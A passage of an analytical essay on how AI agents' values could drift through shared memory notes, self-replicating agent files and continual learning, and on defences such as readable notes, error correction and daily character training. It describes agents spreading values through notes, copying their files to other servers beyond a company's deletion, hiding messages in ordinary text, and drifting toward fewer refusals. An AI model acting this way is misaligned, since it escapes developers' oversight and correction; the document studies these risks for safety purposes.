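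A small advantage would be enough for such a value to spread. Suppose one note in a thousand expresses it, and the ratio of these notes to all others grows by 10 per cent each session because readers take care to pass them on. They will make up half of all notes after about 73 sessions, or roughly a week at ten sessions a day. If readers discard them slightly more often than other notes, they will die out instead. The argument therefore depends on how agents react to these notes, which frozen weights strongly influence.

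*Mind Viruses* found that harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones, that more advanced models tended to resist them better, with exceptions, and that a brief warning in the agents' instructions almost stopped the spread. But Papadopoulos and colleagues designed their ideas to spread, so the experiment is better evidence that agents can pass on such values than that agents would develop them unprompted. Mallen himself calls the risk speculative. A commenter on Redwood Research's essay expects selection among text memories to be weaker and more benign than selection during training, and so thinks deployment probably won't produce power-seeking values if training hasn't. This seems reasonable for a new model, but less so for a population that has shared notes for years, because the effects of weak selection can add up.

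Values could also change through reasoning. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* gives the example of an agent that finds that its goals of being helpful, harmless and honest conflict, and resolves the conflict by ranking one above the others. Without lasting memory, the agent loses that conclusion when the conversation ends, but a shared store can make it the starting point for every agent.

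An agent's culture can also be moved without its original weights. According to *Personality self-replicators*, by Egg Syntax, the files that make an OpenClaw agent distinctive take up about 50 kilobytes. With its history and to-do list, the total is unlikely to exceed about a megabyte, while a large model's weights take up about a terabyte. On a slow home connection of 10 megabits per second, the files would take about a second to upload and the weights more than nine days.

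A copied agent still needs a model to run on, but it can use a different one. People's ideas also spread without their genes, but nobody can pass on everything they have learned. Egg Syntax adds that an agent's files can split, combine and change freely and still work, so the versions that spread best could accumulate. Egg Syntax compares the threat to computer viruses and considers it much less serious than AIs copying their own weights. Copying mainly makes drift harder to undo, because a company that deletes its own files cannot delete a copy on someone else's server.

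### Text that people can inspect and repair

The same properties can also keep drift within bounds. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* distinguishes bounded, legible changes from unbounded, opaque ones. An agent with unbounded updates can move arbitrarily far from the version its developer tested. Text notes are closer to bounded, because a developer can remove them, and they are legible, because a person or another model can read what the agent decided to keep. Human norms are less legible, because researchers have to rely on surveys and observation, and people often cannot describe the norms they follow.

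Keeping notes readable slows drift only if somebody reads them and acts on them. A million notes that each look harmless could together shift a population's values. Redwood Research also warns that agents might be able to hide messages in ordinary text, and that developers may come to prefer memories stored as numbers, which people cannot read, if these work better.

Digital storage can also repair itself. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman use this in an argument about lock-in, the possibility that advanced AI could keep the same goals in force for a very long time. Suppose a system keeps three copies of a text and, each year, every character in each copy has a one in a thousand chance of becoming corrupted. If software compares the copies and goes with the majority, it will get a character wrong only when at least two copies fail. With *q* as the chance of failure in one copy, the probability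 is:

3*q*²(1 − *q*) + *q*³

With *q* at 0.001, this is about three in a million. The software then repairs the damaged copy, so errors do not build up from year to year. More copies reduce the risk further. People have also protected sacred texts by keeping multiple copies.

Error correction preserves a file's wording, but readers may still change how the words are understood. Judges in different centuries have read the same constitution differently because their education and surroundings differed. Frozen weights are unusual because they let a developer preserve the reader along with the text. An instance started fifty years from now with the same weights and file should interpret the file much as the first one did, apart from some randomness and the effects of whatever else is in its context. A model with new weights might interpret it differently.

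The argument is simplest for an AI whose goals sit in a separate file that its other learning cannot affect. A language model's values are probably not separate from its other knowledge, but the argument still holds while its weights stay frozen, because the weights are also a file that a computer can copy and check. Error correction preserves bad norms as faithfully as good ones, so three copies of the furniture company's rule would all have contained the same mistake.

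### Hanson's comparison with human drift

In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Robin Hanson sees no reason to expect digital minds to have very different natural rates of cultural drift from people, if they inherit roughly the human mix of reluctance to change things and admiration for people who campaign for change. He expects everything to happen faster, however, so he compares drift with the overall pace of change. Suppose the economy doubles every 20 years now and would double every four months with digital minds. If drift sped up by the same factor of sixty, a century's worth of drift would take 20 months.

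Hanson also considers what might keep cultures adaptive. He expects much stronger selection among digital minds, because people could make new ones so cheaply that wages would fall to subsistence, and poverty or war could then destroy badly adapted groups. He is less certain that cultures would stay varied, because cheap communication favours a single world culture, though different groups might handle the transition to digital minds differently. A memory store shared by all copies would make culture more uniform, and selection between cultures requires more than one culture.

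None of this depends on frozen weights. Hanson assumes that human-level AI and emulations of human brains would both get their main norms and values from their culture, as people do. He also thinks that the world's cultures drift much faster now than they did centuries ago. If so, people's attitude to change must be partly cultural, since their genes have hardly changed since then. Frozen weights would give every new instance the same initial attitude to change, so a similar acceleration among AI agents would have to come from their notes or circumstances.

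## What happens when the weights are updated

The first premise of the argument against the analogy is that a model's weights stay fixed while culture changes. The human genome changes slowly no matter what anyone decides, but a model's weights stay fixed only because its developer stops training it before release. The developer could leave the model as it is, replace it every few months with a successor trained partly on what earlier models wrote, or let it change its own weights while people use it.

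### Why developers freeze models

Developers usually train a model, freeze it, test it and then release it. The main advantage, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains, is that people use the same model that the testers examined. According to *In-Cell Learning* (2026), an operator who changes the weights later loses the benchmark results, security reviews and sometimes outside approval that the released model has built up, because these apply to one exact set of weights.

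Freezing also saves money. Many users share one set of weights, so a computer can process their requests together. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out that a company would lose this saving if each user's copy learned separately.

As far as companies have disclosed, no frontier model in use at the end of 2026 learns by changing its weights. On 27 October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* described deployed language models as "largely static", with a fixed knowledge cutoff. Companies reveal little about how often they update their models, so outsiders can't rule out exceptions. Cursor's code-completion model does learn by changing its weights, but it does a much narrower job than a frontier model.

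### Successor models and new cohorts

*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) reports that the most common way to add a lot of new data was to discard the old network and train another from scratch on the old and new data together. The new data may include text that earlier models wrote, so a custom that existed only in agents' notes can end up in a later model's weights.

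Suppose the hotel agents avoid the word "problem" for a year, and thousands of their emails become training data. The next model may then avoid the word even if the note telling it to is deleted. In this respect, a successor model resembles a new human cohort.

The comparison also fails because younger generations of people take decades to replace older ones, while a company can move all its agents to a new model in a day, leaving no agents on the old model to object or pass on the old ways.

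Developers also control a successor's upbringing far more closely than any parent or school controls a child's. They can remove the hotel emails from the training data, and they can teach values directly. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* describes a document that explains who Claude should be and why, which Anthropic confirmed using in training. A successor therefore inherits only the parts of its predecessors' culture that its developer lets through, on purpose or by oversight.

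### Updating parts of a network at different rates

Researchers have proposed several ways for a model to learn while in use. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) starts from the contrast between two parts of a standard model. Attention adapts to every new token but retains nothing once the context is gone. The ordinary networks that attention feeds into hold much of what the model learned in training, and they don't change during use.

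Their design, called Hope, fills the gap with a chain of networks that update at different rates. For example, one network might update every 1,000 tokens and the next every 10,000. Both process each token with their current weights. After 1,000 tokens, the faster network adds up the corrections that those tokens suggest and applies them all at once. By the time the slower network makes its first update, the faster one has made ten. For a network that updates every *C* tokens, the rule is:

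*θ*_new = *θ*_old − Σ *η*ₜ*g*ₜ

Here *θ* is the network's weights, *g*ₜ is the correction computed from token *t*, *η*ₜ sets the correction's size, and the sum covers the last *C* tokens. The faster networks adapt quickly but soon overwrite what they have learned. The slower ones keep it longer, so the model can partly recover what the faster ones have lost. The full version of Hope also replaces attention with a memory that adjusts how fast it learns and forgets as it processes text.

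Behrouz and colleagues tested this on Manchu and Kalamang, the two rare languages in the experiment mentioned earlier. They compared how well models translated into English after learning each language separately and after learning both in sequence. With ordinary in-context learning, a model that learned both in sequence translated little better than it could from its original training alone. Hope retained more with each extra level of memory, from one to three. With three, it almost matched what ordinary in-context learning had achieved with one language at a time.

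Two languages are a very short sequence compared with a lifetime of learning, and the models were small. The largest was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters (weights), which the researchers converted to the new design with further training. The largest they trained from scratch had 1.3 billion. An operator could also discard Hope's changes at the end of each session, and the next session would then start without them, as it would with a frozen model.

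### Moving knowledge from context into weights

Hope's networks have a fixed size, so new knowledge competes with old for space. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) adds periods in which the model takes in nothing new and reorganises what it has recently learned.

The first stage, consolidation, happens just before a fast network updates, because the update could overwrite what the network holds. The software calculates the update but doesn't apply it yet. It then adds a small set of new weights to the next slower network and compares two versions of the model. The "teacher" still has the old fast network, while the "student" has the updated one and the new weights. The software trains only the new weights until the student responds much as the teacher does, then applies the postponed update. The slower network now holds what the faster one was about to lose,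 and the slower network's older weights have not changed.

In the second stage, dreaming, the model writes practice material about what it has recently read, with some unrelated knowledge mixed in at random. The software picks the most promising pieces and a few random ones, trains a separate copy of the model on each, and tests the copies. The model then learns to write more of the kind of material that helped.

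The researchers used Llama and Qwen models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. In one test, the models answered questions about a passage they could no longer see. The original model, which had never read the passage, got 31.9 per cent right. Ordinary training on the passage raised this to 33.4 per cent, and the full sleep method raised it to 48.9 per cent. Without dreaming, the sleep method reached only 35.7 per cent. SEAL, an earlier method in which models also write their own training material, reached 46.7 per cent, so most of the gain on this test seems to come from self-written practice.

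Consolidation helped more in the test with two languages, where each extra stage improved the results and three stages nearly restored the single-language scores. On a 2024 mathematics competition, the method raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 73.8 to 79.2 per cent. These tests show that a model can move facts and skills into its weights, but they don't show what would happen to a norm, because none of them concerned values.

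Sleep here resembles human consolidation more closely than the "dreaming" that OpenAI and Anthropic offer, which only rewrites text. But researchers don't all mean the same thing by "sleep". In Lee, Zhang and colleagues' *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026), the model pauses to make extra passes over recent text and refine its stored activations. This helps it learn from context, but its weights stay fixed during use.

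A more direct approach is for a model to edit its own weights. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) tested this partly by having a model repair a damaged copy of itself. In a commentary with the same title, Downes (2026) notes that the model had 27 billion parameters and that self-repair worked better in larger models. He thinks people may later see the paper as a turning point, though repairing known damage is much easier to check than learning well from months of use.

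### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

Continual training can cause catastrophic forgetting, where new learning overwrites old skills. It can also cause loss of plasticity, where the network gradually gets worse at learning anything new, whether or not it remembers the old material.

Dohare and colleagues showed loss of plasticity with a long series of image tasks. In each task, a network learned to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses, then moved on to another pair. The tasks did not get harder. Networks scored up to 88 per cent on the early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did little or no better than a much simpler linear model. In another test, a simulated ant got better at walking for about 3 million training steps and then got worse. After 20 million steps, it failed every attempt, even though its surroundings had not changed.

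Many of the networks' units had become almost inactive. The researchers' remedy, continual backpropagation, gives a tiny share of the least-used units new random weights at each step, like those set at the start of training. With this change, the image networks kept learning.

Language models can lose plasticity too, as Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) found in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*. They trained models on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens of each language at a time. At intervals, they taught Vietnamese to a copy of the model, measured how quickly it learned, and threw the copy away. Training on the other languages at first helped the larger models learn Vietnamese, but every model eventually began to get worse at it. The start of the decline followed this rule:

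*T* = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × *P*^0.8269

Here *P* is the number of parameters, excluding those that only convert tokens into numbers, and *T* is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline begins. For a billion parameters, *T* is about 360, or 1.8 trillion tokens. Doubling *P* multiplies *T* by about 1.8, which delays the decline but doesn't prevent it. The largest model in the experiment had only 314 million parameters, so any prediction for frontier models is a long extrapolation. The decline also appeared when the researchers mixed all eight languages, so sudden changes of task can't be the whole cause.

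Researchers disagree about whether forgetting can be cured. Richard Sutton, one of Dohare's co-authors, calls it "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. But the 2024 experiments are weak evidence for this, because they measured how well networks learned new tasks, and in one of the main tests the networks kept training on the old material. Behrouz and Razaviyayn's team say Hope has not solved forgetting in general. They argue that a network of limited size has to forget some things to make room for others.

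Better training methods can still greatly reduce forgetting. *STABLE* (2026) cut it to 2.80 per cent on one series of images, from 25.74 per cent with a standard method. Adding new weights during sleep also helps, but a model can't grow forever.

Neither problem is much like ageing in brains. A person who learns a second language rarely loses the first while still using it, and Dehaene's work on reading found that a new skill could develop without shrinking the brain areas for faces or houses. People's ability to learn grammar declines with age even when researchers account for experience, whereas a network's ability to learn declines with the amount of training it has had. Weights left on a disk for twenty years would learn as well as on the day they were saved. Engineers can also reset a network's inactive units or return to an earlier copy, which nobody can do with a brain.

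### When experience changes the prior

If experience changes the weights, wiping an agent's memory no longer restores its old behaviour, because its prior has changed. The culture is then not guaranteed to return to where it began, just as it wasn't in the village whose prior followed its customs.

*Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* (2026) trained small models on three tasks in turn and measured how far their next-word probabilities moved from those of the original model. The measure, KL divergence, is zero when the probabilities are identical. For a Gemma model, it was 3.0 after the first task, 3.7 after the second and 8.0 after the third. Qwen and Llama models stayed closer to their starting points for two tasks, then moved sharply on the third. Word probabilities aren't values, but a shift in them shows that the model would respond differently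 than before, even without its notes.

Training on ordinary tasks can also affect a model's behavior more directly. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) tracked 15 aspects of alignment (how well a model behaves as its developers intend) while models learned new tasks. Safety, factual accuracy and responsiveness to control were often among the most vulnerable. Training models to imitate example answers caused the largest changes, much larger than rewarding them for answers that passed a software check.

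The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines how this could happen while a model is in use. Suppose a coding assistant refuses some security requests, and users who object usually turn out to have good reasons. If the assistant learns from what satisfies users, it may gradually refuse less often, even though nobody has attacked it or decided to change its values. The developer could delete a harmful document from a frozen model's memory, but has no reliable way to remove a single lesson from updated weights.

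The developer can still return the model fully to its earlier state by restoring a saved copy of the old weights, but the model then loses everything useful it has learned since.

A model that kept learning while in use would be more like an adult, whose brain stays plastic, but the comparison has limits. A change in one adult's brain stays with that adult, while a company can send one update to every copy of a model. Adults' values also tend to change slowly, whereas a network's conduct can change very fast. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) taught simulated learners to follow rules of conduct and then rewarded them only for completing tasks. In networks that did not replay earlier experience as they learned, the chance of breaking a rule rose from under 1 per cent to over 99 per cent within five exposures to each situation.

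### Whether character training could hold values in place

If training can change a model's values, more training might change them back. In character training, developers train a model to have a particular personality and set of values, often from a written description called a constitution. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that a model that learns while in use could receive a little character training every day before it returns to use.

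A small model shows how well this could work. Suppose use moves some value by *d* points a day, always in the same direction, and the daily training then removes a share *r* of the distance *x* from the target:

*x*′ = (1 − *r*)(*x* + *d*)

The distance settles at (1 − *r*)*d*/*r*. If *d* is 0.1 and *r* is 5 per cent, the distance never exceeds 2 points, whereas a year without character training would add 36.5 points. If *r* is only 1 per cent, the distance settles at 9.9 points. The training therefore doesn't have to undo all of each day's drift, as long as it keeps working. Loss of plasticity could weaken the training, but if the model also became slower to learn from its users, *d* would fall too.

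There is fair evidence that character training can establish a value. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) trained three models to adopt 11 personas, from humorous to malevolent. These personas withstood hostile prompts better than personas created by written instructions or by directly adjusting the models' activations. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) trained models to avoid risk, and where the training succeeded, the preference persisted when researchers presented the decision differently. However, Gemma models acquired the preference much more readily than Qwen models, so *r* could differ a lot between models.

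A model's character can withstand a hostile prompt more easily than further training. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) cites mixed results on further training. In one earlier study, character training reduced the broader misbehaviour that can follow when developers train a model not to refuse requests. In others, later training to improve a model's abilities erased some effects of earlier alignment training, as did a small amount of conflicting data. *Angles of Attack for Continual Learning Safety* presents as a research goal a character that is hard to override even by training the weights directly.

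Developers could also limit how far each update moves the model. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) describes a general method that penalises departures from earlier approved behaviour. A penalty of this kind reduced the drift in the study of 15 aspects of alignment but did not stop it. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) instead filtered out the training examples that would have changed the weights most. The filtering preserved alignment well in Qwen models but only modestly in a Llama model, and it required 51 per cent more computation.

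Another option is to replay old lessons. In *Alignment by Socialization*, learners that kept replaying their whole past still followed the rules almost without exception after the rewards changed. But replay also preserves bad habits. When learners were first rewarded only for completing tasks, some with full replay still broke the rules about 10 per cent of the time after 20,000 generations of learning from people.

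None of these studies alternated ordinary use with daily character training for months, as the proposal requires. The character that the training aims for would also have to stay the same. Maiya and colleagues trained their models partly on reflections the models wrote about their own character. If a model that had already drifted wrote the next day's reflections, the training could reinforce the drift. Developers could reduce this risk by having a frozen copy of the original model write the reflections instead.
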